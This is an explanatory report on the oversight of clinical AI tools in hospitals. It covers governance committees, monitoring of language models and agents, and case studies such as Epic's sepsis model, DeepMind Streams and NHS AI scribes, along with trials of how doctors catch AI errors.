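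Developing oversight arrangements locally can also help. *Establishing organizational AI governance in healthcare* describes how a large Canadian hospital system, early in its use of AI, started with interviews and workshops, which led to policies and a governance committee. The resulting arrangement fitted the organisation, but the paper's abstract gives no results for patients.

### Language models and their updates

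These processes work best for a tool that does one job and changes rarely. A language model can do many jobs, and its vendor may change it without telling the hospital. Under the Duke scheme, the deployment team must define the range of permitted uses and test the model across it. This is manageable for a model that only summarises records, but much harder for a general assistant that clinicians can ask anything. Wells and colleagues report that generative AI is difficult to review when it affects patient care, partly because there are no standard measures of performance and people have to read so much output.

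Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose monitoring these models by capability, such as summarising or translating, and pooling evidence from every task that uses each capability. They contrast language models with conventional models, such as those for sepsis, which learn from a particular set of patients and so tend to perform worse as patients change. A general language model is not trained for one hospital task in one population, and its performance can vary with the wording of the prompt, outdated knowledge or the setting. Several tools built on the same model may share a weakness.

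A hypothetical hospital uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from conversations and write discharge instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information in each task, but the reports for any one task are too few to show a pattern. The hospital pools the reports, finds that the model omits information when the input is too long, and shortens the input for all three tasks.

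A hypothetical example shows why this could work. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 outputs a month from each of three tasks and normally find omissions in 10 from each. One month they find 15 from each. For any one task, chance alone would produce 15 or more about 8% of the time, so the hospital might reasonably do nothing. Across all three tasks, reviewers find 45 when they expected 30, and a total that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

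Pooling can also hide a problem. If omissions doubled to 20 in discharge instructions and stayed at 10 in each of the other tasks, the pooled total would be 40. Chance would produce a total of at least 40 about 5% of the time, but at least 20 omissions in discharge instructions only about 0.3% of the time. A hospital therefore needs to track both the pooled total and the count for each task, and Kellogg and colleagues expect very high-risk uses to still be monitored separately.

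One proposal for saving staff time is to have a second language model screen most outputs and people review the ones it flags. The second model needs validation too, since people will never see the errors it misses. A central team would run the monitoring, each department would see its own results, and a named person would find the cause when performance drops. Clinicians may also lose skills they no longer use, which makes it hard to switch off a failing model, so the proposal includes regular practice without AI on important tasks. The example used to illustrate the proposal is invented, and no hospital has yet shown that the approach works.

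Frequent updates create a further problem, because a committee that meets monthly cannot examine every version of a tool that changes weekly. *AEGIS* proposes using measured thresholds to sort updates into four groups: approve, approve with conditions, send to clinical review, or reject. In a validation exercise with a sepsis model, the system used all four. One version went to clinical review because it fell short of a fixed performance reference. Comparing every version with the same reference is a good safeguard against the accumulation of small changes that Price described. But the rule can detect only problems that affect its measures, so clinicians and engineers still have to choose those measures and their limits.

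### Limits on what an agent may do

With agents, the committee has to decide which actions to allow as well as whether the output is good enough. *AI governance has to follow the work* (Josephson, 2026), a trade-press report from a conference, gives the example of agents that Oracle is developing to handle referrals. Reading a referral, suggesting a destination, putting the referral in a queue and updating the patient's record are separate actions. A hospital could approve the first two and require staff to confirm the others. If it approved "automated referrals" as a single use, it might not notice that it had also given the agent permission to change records.

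*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such limits into software. Each AI function would have a card listing its intended patients, required inputs, units, exclusions and fallback. An agent could propose the next step in a patient's care, but a separate layer of software would check the card and the care pathway before allowing it. This layer would block actions outside the permitted use and send risky decisions to a clinician. For example, it could stop a sepsis function from calculating a score if a lactate result was in an unexpected unit.

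Building a tool's licence limits into its software would automate some of the compliance officer's work. If the licence covers only adults, the software could block the tool from running for a 15-year-old, so the hospital would not depend on a busy nurse remembering the licence. But someone has to write the limits correctly and update them, and too many stops would add to the alerts that staff ignore.

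Xu and colleagues describe nine functions for osteoporosis care. They call this an architectural specification and do not claim that nine validated modules are operating. They would validate each function before registering it, then run the system in silent deployment before live use. Each move to a new phase would require preset acceptance criteria, named clinical and technical owners, and a way to return to the previous version. They name no compliance owner for these decisions, although the limits on each function would include legal ones.

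### What the work costs in time and staff

The best evidence on the time involved comes from England. In 2023, NHS England launched the AI Diagnostic Fund, which gave £21 million to 12 regional imaging networks covering 66 hospital trusts. The money was for AI that reads chest X-rays and CT scans, partly to find lung cancer sooner. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) covers ten of the networks and draws on 51 interviews, 166 documents and 57 observations, mostly of governance meetings.

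The programme expected networks to agree contracts by November 2023. The three networks that the researchers studied most closely signed theirs in March, May and September 2024, four to ten months late. Clinical use was due to start in December 2023 but began in the first sites in May 2024. The tools were live in 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025, 18 months after the planned start.

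Governance was one of several causes of delay. Trusts had their own approval procedures and templates, and many could not or would not process another trust's forms. Some governance committees met so rarely that projects had to wait for a signature. Suppliers that lost bids also challenged the decisions, sometimes with legal action, and networks often had to connect the tools to a different IT system in each trust.

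The delays are weaker evidence against three-role oversight than they seem. Much of the extra work came from repeating similar checks in different trusts, whereas three-role oversight has people with different knowledge make different checks. Some networks used a similar division to save effort when their selection panels were struggling with large amounts of technical documentation, asking each member to judge only the criteria in their own field. In one trust, the clinical safety officer assessed the hazard documents during an extended project meeting, which led to faster approval. One case proves little, but it shows how a joint session can replace weeks of correspondence.

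Interviewees said dedicated project managers also made a clear difference. The managers arranged meetings, kept to timetables and knew whom to ask. Without them, clinical and IT staff did this work on top of their normal jobs. If a hospital budgets for a clinician, an engineer and a compliance officer but no coordinator, the coordination may fall to the clinician.

Ramsay and colleagues could not measure costs or effects on patients because the tools arrived too late. They also spoke mainly to people closely involved in the programme, so they may have missed more critical views. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* is the protocol for a wider evaluation that includes costs and effects on patients.

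Monitoring adds to the work each year. The supplement to *From Principles to Practice* suggests reviewing high-risk tools 3, 6 and 12 months after launch, then annually; moderate-risk tools after 6 and 12 months, then every two years; and low-risk tools once within the first year. Suppose a hospital launches 40 tools in one year: 20 low-risk (half, as at Advocate), 10 moderate-risk and 10 high-risk. It would need 20 + 20 + 30 = 70 reviews in the first year. If each took three people two hours, that would be 420 staff hours, or about a quarter of a full-time job. In later years the same tools would need about 15 scheduled reviews a year, plus any prompted by incidents or updates. A large hospital could manage this, but the estimate excludes the original testing, which is likely to take far longer.

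### What small hospitals can share or buy in

A small hospital can start with the departments it already has. *AI healthcare governance framework* describes an arrangement for limited capacity in which one coordinator sends the relevant parts of the project team's checklist to IT, legal and clinical governance. In its example, a hospital is considering an emergency triage tool. Each department reviews its own part, and the coordinator notices that nobody has tested whether the tool is fair to different groups. The coordinator seeks outside advice, and the hospital either proceeds with safeguards or waits.

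The example shows how useful a coordinator can be, but emergency triage is an odd choice because an error can delay urgent care. Under the framework, hospitals with limited capacity should concentrate on lower-risk or operationally critical tools. A small hospital would do better to begin with a tool whose mistakes staff can see and correct.

Healthcare organisations can also learn from one another's experience. *AI Governance*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a group of ten varied healthcare organisations that met to find workable strategies, particularly for organisations without AI teams. Joyce and colleagues list several networks in which hospitals exchange advice, and suggest that hospitals share parts of their inventories, such as a tool's known risks. They also want policymakers to consider legal protection for such sharing, because a hospital may hesitate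 to publish a failure that a patient's lawyer could use against it.

Registries could solve a problem that advice cannot, which is that a single hospital may see too few errors to tell whether its AI tool is getting worse. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that automatically collects results from certain AI tools at participating hospitals, reports back to each hospital and looks for wider trends. If each hospital saw two missed bleeds a year, a registry of 200 hospitals would record about 400 and could detect a much smaller change than one hospital could. So far this registry covers only certain radiology tools, so it would not help with a sepsis alert.

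Buying an evaluation is quicker than doing one, but Wells and colleagues warn that relying only on outside evaluations can introduce bias and conflicts of interest. For high-risk tools, they suggest that smaller systems consider regional partnerships or ties to a larger organisation. The larger partner could provide the committee and the data scientists, while the small hospital keeps its own clinical owner and the right to refuse a tool its partner has approved.

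## Failures and rescues at the handoffs

In four well-documented cases, hospitals or doctors used software that one kind of expert had accepted and another kind would probably have questioned. In a fifth case, nurses complained about a tool and their hospital switched it off within weeks.

Cases like these are a poor guide to how often such problems occur or how often reviews prevent them. Suppose joint reviews examine 100 tools with serious defects and stop 90 of them. The other ten reach patients, and researchers publish papers about two. Anyone who counted the papers would find two failures and none of the 90 successes. Those near misses are recorded at most briefly in a committee's minutes, and hospitals have little reason to publish them.

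In hindsight, it also seems obvious that a clinician would have noticed that a tool was predicting the wrong thing, but at the time the clinician might have been reading a form with forty other answers on it. People who write up failures also tend to settle on one cause when there were several. A fairer test is whether someone in the missing role, knowing only what the hospital could have known then, would have had an ordinary reason to ask the question that would have exposed the problem. The answer is still a judgement, since nobody can rerun the decision.

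| Case | What the tool did | Who took part | What went missing | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, from 2018 | Scored patients' risk of sepsis | Vendor and hospitals | What the vendor's accuracy figure meant | Researchers at a hospital that used it | A new version in 2022 |
| The same model at Michigan, 2020 | The same | Nurses and the hospital's AI committee | Nothing, because the complaints reached the committee | Nurses | The hospital paused the alerts |
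| Care-management algorithm, 2019 | Selected patients for extra help | Developer and health systems | The difference between the cost of care and the need for it | Academic researchers | An estimate of what a remedy would achieve |
| Streams, 2015 to 2017 | Warned staff of kidney injury | A London hospital trust and DeepMind | Adequate notice to patients about their data | The data protection regulator, after public reports | A formal undertaking, without a fine |
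| AI scribes, 2025 to 2026 | Drafted notes of consultations | Suppliers and clinicians | Safety, privacy and device checks | NHS England | A warning, a supplier registry and new guidance |

### What a vendor's accuracy figure meant

Epic Systems sells electronic health records to a large share of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is proprietary, so hospitals that didn't test it themselves had to rely on Epic's reported AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

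Karandeep Singh and colleagues checked the model on their own hospital's records from December 2018 to October 2019. Its AUC was only 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (guessing would give 0.5).

The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It missed 67% of the cases, and about 12% of its alerts were right. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study from two emergency departments in Houston, describes the thresholds behind these figures as standard. The invented alert in the earlier example was considerably better, since it caught 60% of cases and was right one time in five.

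Doctors had also treated most of the 843 patients in time without needing the alert. Only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 stays the model flagged. If a nurse spent ten minutes checking each flagged patient, the checks would take more than six hours for each patient who might have been treated sooner. That could still be worthwhile for a condition present in one in three patients who die in hospital, but the 1,709 cases the model missed are harder to defend.

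Epic and Michigan got different results largely because they counted different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and services, and dated its onset from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model also used antibiotics as an input, which *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists among the possible reasons for its poor performance. A score that rises after the doctor has ordered antibiotics can therefore look like a success, but the Michigan researchers did not count such late alerts as successes. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

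A joint review could plausibly have found this before launch. A physician who treats sepsis has reason to ask what Epic counted as sepsis and when it considered sepsis to have begun. A data scientist can then rerun the score on local records under a better definition. The physician could not have done that rerun alone, and the data scientist alone might have accepted the billing codes. A compliance officer would probably have contributed little beyond securing a contractual right to test the model. But only a hospital with its own data scientists could have done this review, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without any internal validation.

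### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems while the old version ran silently. For each health system, they found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Alerts that are right | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
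|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site and every threshold, but a threshold that suits one hospital can be quite wrong for another. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. The AUC alone doesn't predict the workload either. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

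Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who already had sepsis by then. At Michigan, this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. The 60% sensitivity applies to the other 70%, so the model would have given a usable warning for about 42% of all cases. Clinicians may recognise many of the excluded patients anyway because they arrive so ill. Even so, a hospital that planned its sepsis care around the 60% figure would get fewer usable warnings than it expected.

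All four health systems had tuned the model to their own patients before using it, so the study gives no results for the model as supplied. A small hospital without the staff to tune the model cannot assume that it will perform as well there. The study also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

An engineer and a nurse could disagree about how well a sepsis model works and both be right, because the engineer may report results per patient while the nurse has to deal with every alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the new version of one model had an AUC of 0.86 when the researchers counted each hospital stay once, and 14.5% of the flagged patients had sepsis. When they counted every prediction separately, the AUC fell to 0.62 and only about 4% of alerts were right, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true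 one. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so it can flag the same patient many times during a week-long stay. Wong and colleagues simulated suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts a nurse receives but does not make any single alert more accurate.

Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version, and that more than 100 organisations still used the original. Some may have a decent reason to keep it. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* mentions providers who reported success with the first version, and in the four-system test its AUC ranged from 0.65 at the worst site to 0.84 at the best. The Michigan result therefore doesn't prove that the old model was poor everywhere, but a hospital that has never tested it can't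 know which result is closer to its own.

### The nurses' complaints at Michigan

The same model was involved in the case where the handoff worked. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the model's sepsis alerts because nurses had reported that there were too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision. The committee's chair co-wrote the paper, so this is an insider's account.

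Alert counts support the nurses. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case in four health systems, including Michigan's. Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, and the share of patients who set off an alert had risen from 9% to 21%.

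The cause is less certain. Finlayson and colleagues blame dataset shift, a change in the data that causes drift. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but a virus was now causing many of the fevers. In the 2021 count, Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had cancelled elective operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But cancellations alone cannot account for the rise, because having fewer healthy patients increases the share of patients who set off alerts, not the number. If every patient behind the original 953 alerts had stayed, they would have made up 14% of the smaller patient total. The other 410 alerts a day came from sicker patients, false alarms, or both, and the study did not test which.

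The committee could act without settling this question because even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are overstretched, and the hospital's usual response to a sepsis alert may not suit a viral disease. An engineer watching a dashboard would have seen the alerts increase but might reasonably have concluded that the model was correctly finding sicker patients, while the nurses knew they could not keep up. Neither paper measured whether patients with bacterial sepsis waited longer for treatment during the pause, so the pause's overall effect on patients is unknown.

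It also helped that the failure produced so many extra alerts that nurses could hardly overlook them. If the pandemic had instead made the model stop sending alerts, as in the invented example of the changed lactate units, the same nurses would have seen nothing to complain about. Finlayson and colleagues propose a checklist that gives the committee and frontline clinicians separate changes to watch for. For example, the IT department's routines should flag any change to systems that feed a model, while clinicians flag new templates and other record-keeping changes that IT may miss. They also want committees to tell people who report a concern that someone has noted it and, where appropriate, acted on it. This is sensible, because a nurse who never hears back may not report the next problem.

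Although Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decommissioned the model, the withdrawal did not last. Wong and colleagues report in their 2026 validation that all four health systems, including Michigan, were using the original model's alerts before they changed to the new version. Michigan changed in November 2024. By then, its own researchers had published their finding that the original performed poorly. Wong and colleagues do not explain why the hospital resumed the alerts. A hospital that has organised its sepsis response around an alert may prefer a weak one to none. Wong and colleagues do mention that they could not test both versions silently because the sites depended on the alerts for care.

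### Cost as a stand-in for need

A model can predict its target accurately and still select the wrong patients. American health systems use commercial algorithms to find people with complex health needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used one that measured need by the predicted cost of a patient's care. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less money on them. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

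An invented example shows why better engineering would not have helped. A programme has 200 places. One hundred white patients with serious illness cost $10,000 a year each, 100 white patients with moderate illness cost $8,000, and 100 Black patients with serious illness cost $7,000 because they see doctors less often. An algorithm that predicts cost perfectly will fill the programme with the white patients and leave out all the seriously ill Black patients. Engineers who compared its predictions with actual costs would find no errors.

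According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The bias was therefore excluding more than half of the Black patients who should have qualified. The 46.5% figure is an estimate, not a result from a hospital that had removed the disparity.

A doctor would not necessarily have spotted this. The researchers call the algorithm typical of an approach used across the industry. Many health systems had bought such tools, and at least some of their clinicians presumably looked at them. Cost can also seem a reasonable target, since it is easy to obtain from records and sick people usually cost more to treat.

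Separate reviews tend to miss this kind of combined defect. The engineer knows that the target is cost but may not know which patients go without care. A doctor in a poor neighbourhood knows which patients do, but may assume that a "risk score" measures illness. The compliance officer knows that a racial gap in services could be unlawful but has no reason to suspect one. They would be more likely to discover the problem if they met, but they might still decide that cost was a good enough measure of illness. A more reliable safeguard is to compare, as the researchers did, how sick patients in different groups are when they have the same score. A hospital can do this only if somebody asks for the comparison and somebody else can get the data.

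### Safety tests that broke data protection law

The Royal Free, an NHS trust in London, worked with the AI company Google DeepMind on Streams, an app that warned staff of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The deployed app used a fixed algorithm rather than machine learning, so it was not strictly clinical AI. The case is still relevant because a hospital that tested a machine-learning tool on the same records would have faced much the same legal problem.

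Under an agreement with the Royal Free trust dated 30 September 2015, DeepMind would process about 1.6 million partial patient records containing identifiable information. These included records of patients treated in the previous five years, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) says the trust provided the data for clinical safety tests of an app. On 3 July 2017, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, ruled that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017) lists the shortcomings the ICO found, including that the trust had not adequately informed patients that it would use their data in the test.

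The clinicians and engineers were trying to act responsibly by testing an app before relying on it. Using more records improves such a test but worsens the data protection problem. A privacy specialist would have had an ordinary reason to ask why the tests of a kidney alert needed so many people's records, whether staff could remove the names first, and how the patients would find out. Somebody had evidently given the law some thought, since the hospital and the company had signed an agreement, but such an agreement does not inform patients.

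Of the four failures, this one seems among the easiest for a joint review to catch, since telling people how an organisation will use their data is a basic part of data protection. The ICO did not rule until 21 months after the agreement, and WiredGov's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) records that the regulator had acted after reports about the use of Streams. The trust signed an undertaking to, among other things, establish a proper legal basis for future processing.

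The ICO did not impose a fine and allowed Streams to keep using the data. In *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, the law firm A&O Shearman doubts that the failures were of a kind likely to cause the substantial damage or distress required for a fine. The case is therefore evidence of unlawful use of data, not of clinical injury.

### AI scribes that arrived before the checks

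AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Clinicians have good reason to want them. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* cites an NHS England-sponsored study in which scribes increased direct interaction with patients by 23.5% and shortened appointments by 8.2%.

NHS England first published its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025) on 27 April 2025. Six weeks later, its national chief clinical information officer wrote in a warning that non-compliant products were "still being widely used in clinical practice", as quoted in Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. Liability for these products would rest with the local trust, the practice or individual clinicians, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety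 risk’ AI projects* (2025).

Suppliers had been approaching family doctors directly. *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), from Essex LMC, a local committee that represents these doctors, lists the requirements. A practice needed a clinical safety risk assessment and a data protection impact assessment before it started, and the product had to be registered as a medical device, in at least the lowest class. A doctor can check a draft against the consultation she has just finished, but the draft doesn't show her how long the supplier keeps the recording or whether it uses patients' voices to train other products.

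A joint review would almost certainly have found the missing documents, because compliance staff check for them. But where a doctor simply started using a scribe, there was no joint review. Impatience may not be the only reason doctors did this. Essex LMC reports that access to suppliers that appeared to meet the standards was uneven, partly because NHS digital teams were slow to approve some suppliers' connections to doctors' record systems. Some people will accept a salesman's free trial when the approved route is slow. The warning was about the risk of harm from products without proper assurance, and is not evidence that scribes had injured anyone.

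In January 2026, NHS England opened a registry of self-certified suppliers. By March it listed 19, according to HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026). Hospitals can consult each supplier's evidence there instead of requesting it separately, which should save work. But NHS England checks only that the submissions are complete and does not endorse the products. A hospital that mistakes a listing for an approval would again be using an unchecked product.

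The current version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* comes fairly close to dividing oversight among clinicians, engineers and compliance staff for this one type of tool. It tells organisations to assign a clinical safety officer, involve privacy and cybersecurity specialists early, and collect their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Users must review each output before anyone acts on it. The guidance limits pilots to four months so that suppliers cannot avoid the rules by running a pilot indefinitely.

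The 2025 warning's requirement for device registration no longer applies to some scribes. On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). Under this guidance, a scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a conversation for a clinician to review. A practice that had rejected such a scribe for lacking device registration would have followed the NHS advice of 2025, but could not give the same reason now. Someone has to revisit old decisions when the rules change, including decisions to refuse a tool.

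Doctors' organisations objected to the MHRA's decision. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians argues that AI scribes do more than take dictation, because they decide what is important enough to include in a summary. It predicts that more of the responsibility for errors will fall on clinicians and trusts. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports the complaint that the regulator relies on doctors to judge products' accuracy without training them to do so.

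The college has a point about summaries. If a patient mentions chest pain in passing and the draft leaves it out, the doctor will notice only if they remember the remark. But the old requirement may have protected patients less than it seemed to, because makers of devices in the lowest class generally certify their own products. Registration made the maker answerable to the device regulator but did not mean an outsider had measured how often the scribe left things out.

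The college also objects that similar products may fall under different rules because of how companies market them. In one of the MHRA's own examples, a scribe that only summarises becomes a medical device if its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", even though the software is the same. A compliance officer therefore has to read the supplier's website and sales presentations as well as the technical file.

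A scribe's regulatory status can also change after the hospital has approved it. In another of the MHRA's examples, a scribe offers "generated insights" with suggested diagnoses, which makes it a medical device even if an on-screen notice warns doctors not to rely on them. A supplier could add such a feature in a routine update. The doctor would see a new button and the engineer a new version number, but neither would necessarily know that the product might now need certification. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the MHRA on the day of the guidance, tells boards to have a process for reviewing such changes, and to have contracts that let them manage the changes at each model update. The review can start only if the doctor tells someone about the new button or the supplier has to announce it in advance.

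## Experiments on reviewers, mixed teams and handoffs

Case histories can suggest that an extra reviewer would have changed the outcome, but only a comparison can show it. Nobody appears to have compared three-role oversight as a whole with any other arrangement. Researchers have tested parts of it, mostly with doctors who read invented cases. These experiments provide a fair amount of evidence on how well clinicians catch an AI's mistakes, but very little on what engineers and compliance staff add.

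### When the AI gives doctors wrong advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Each of 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT, which were unaltered for half the physicians and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, specified errors that were subtle and clinically significant but that trained doctors should be able to identify.

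Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which version of the advice each doctor had received. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The difference was 18.3 points for the doctors' first choice of diagnosis alone.

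These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the flawed group contained no error. If the whole loss came from the cases with errors, accuracy on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the other participants lost no accuracy, the loss on cases with errors was closer to 40 points among those who consulted it.

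The trial had no group without AI and no group without training, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone or whether the training helped. However, a large problem remained after 20 hours of training, which matters to any hospital that plans to rely on a course.

Experienced reviewers make fewer errors when an AI suggestion is wrong, but they still make many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. With correct suggestions, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. With wrong ones, the figure was 19.8% for inexperienced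 readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and 45.5% for very experienced readers. A hospital would do well to choose a senior radiologist as reviewer, but even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Explanations from the AI may not solve the problem either. *AI Consilium*, a 2026 paper on AI second opinions, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and reports that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. A hospital also cannot rely on asking reviewers how sure they are. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision-support tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not, and their confidence did not follow the tool's accuracy.

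In the experiments with ChatGPT and mammograms, between 30% and 50% of the suggestions were wrong in the test cases that mattered. Tools in use can be wrong much less often. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. In 477 readings, a pathologist who had been wrong without the AI was right with it. Even if all 120 wrong predictions had misled a pathologist who would otherwise have been right, the gains would have outnumbered the losses by about four to one. Some of the 477 gains may have come only from seeing the same case a second time, but the margin is wide.

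Rare errors may also be harder to catch, because a pathologist who has just seen 40 correct predictions has little reason to suspect the next one. A doctor who has spotted one absurd recommendation will probably read the others with more care. An experiment would have to vary the error rate to test this.

Most randomised evidence on this kind of AI help comes from written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out, and results may differ in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, which is some reassurance that doctors were not copying it. But doctors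 who ignored the chatbot would produce the same result as doctors who checked it carefully, so this is weak evidence that doctors would catch its errors.

### Doctors who review an AI's consultations

A hospital might instead let the AI do most of the work and have a doctor approve the result. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Google's system, g-AMIE, interviewed the patient by text chat without giving individual medical advice, then wrote a note with likely diagnoses, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A primary care doctor read everything, edited it, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

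For comparison, two groups of clinicians did the same interviews and wrote the same kind of notes. One group had 20 early-career doctors, and the other had ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. Twenty experienced doctors reviewed the work without knowing who had done it, and 19 other doctors rated the results.

After review, the AI's top diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career doctors. The reviewers approved the AI's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases.

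The effect of the reviewers' edits is more relevant to oversight. The edits improved diagnostic quality in four of the AI's cases, reduced it in 13 and made no difference in 43. They improved it in 12 of the early-career doctors' cases and in ten of those from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Overall, the reviewers helped somewhat when a person had written the note, but did slightly more harm than good to the AI's diagnoses.

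The AI still needs review, because the reviewers consistently corrected details that it had made up. Its notes left less room for improvement, and many of the edits only shortened them, for example by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis, which the raters may have wanted. Vedadi and colleagues also suspect that the usual ways of judging medical notes work less well when an AI has written them. Even so, the raters judged the reviewing doctor's decision appropriate in only half of the AI's cases, a poor result for doctors with a median of 12 years' experience.

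The researchers did not plant dangerous errors, so the study can't show what share of such errors a reviewer would catch. Reviewing one of the AI's cases took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, but a clinic that expected a quick signature would still have set aside far too little time. Reviewers also said they wanted more flexible ways to escalate a case or contact the patient.

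Live supervision takes still more staff. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 real patients chatted with a related system, AMIE, before an urgent care appointment in Boston. A doctor watched every chat by screen-sharing and could stop it for reasons such as a risk of clinical harm, though this was never necessary. Afterwards the supervisor corrected any errors with the patient, and a different doctor saw the patient at the appointment.

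Supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, which is encouraging, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. Triage staff had already excluded emergencies, and the study left out pregnant patients and mental health complaints. It also had no comparison group. Because no chat met the criteria for stopping, the study did not test whether supervisors would recognise one that did.

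Neither study included anyone, such as an engineer, whose job was to look for patterns across the consultations.

### Errors that clinicians and models share

A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers miss the same problems, as the earlier calculation with correlated errors showed. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (October 2026) propose a way for hospitals to measure this overlap between their clinicians and a language model. The paper is conceptual and contains a worked example but no measurements of its own.

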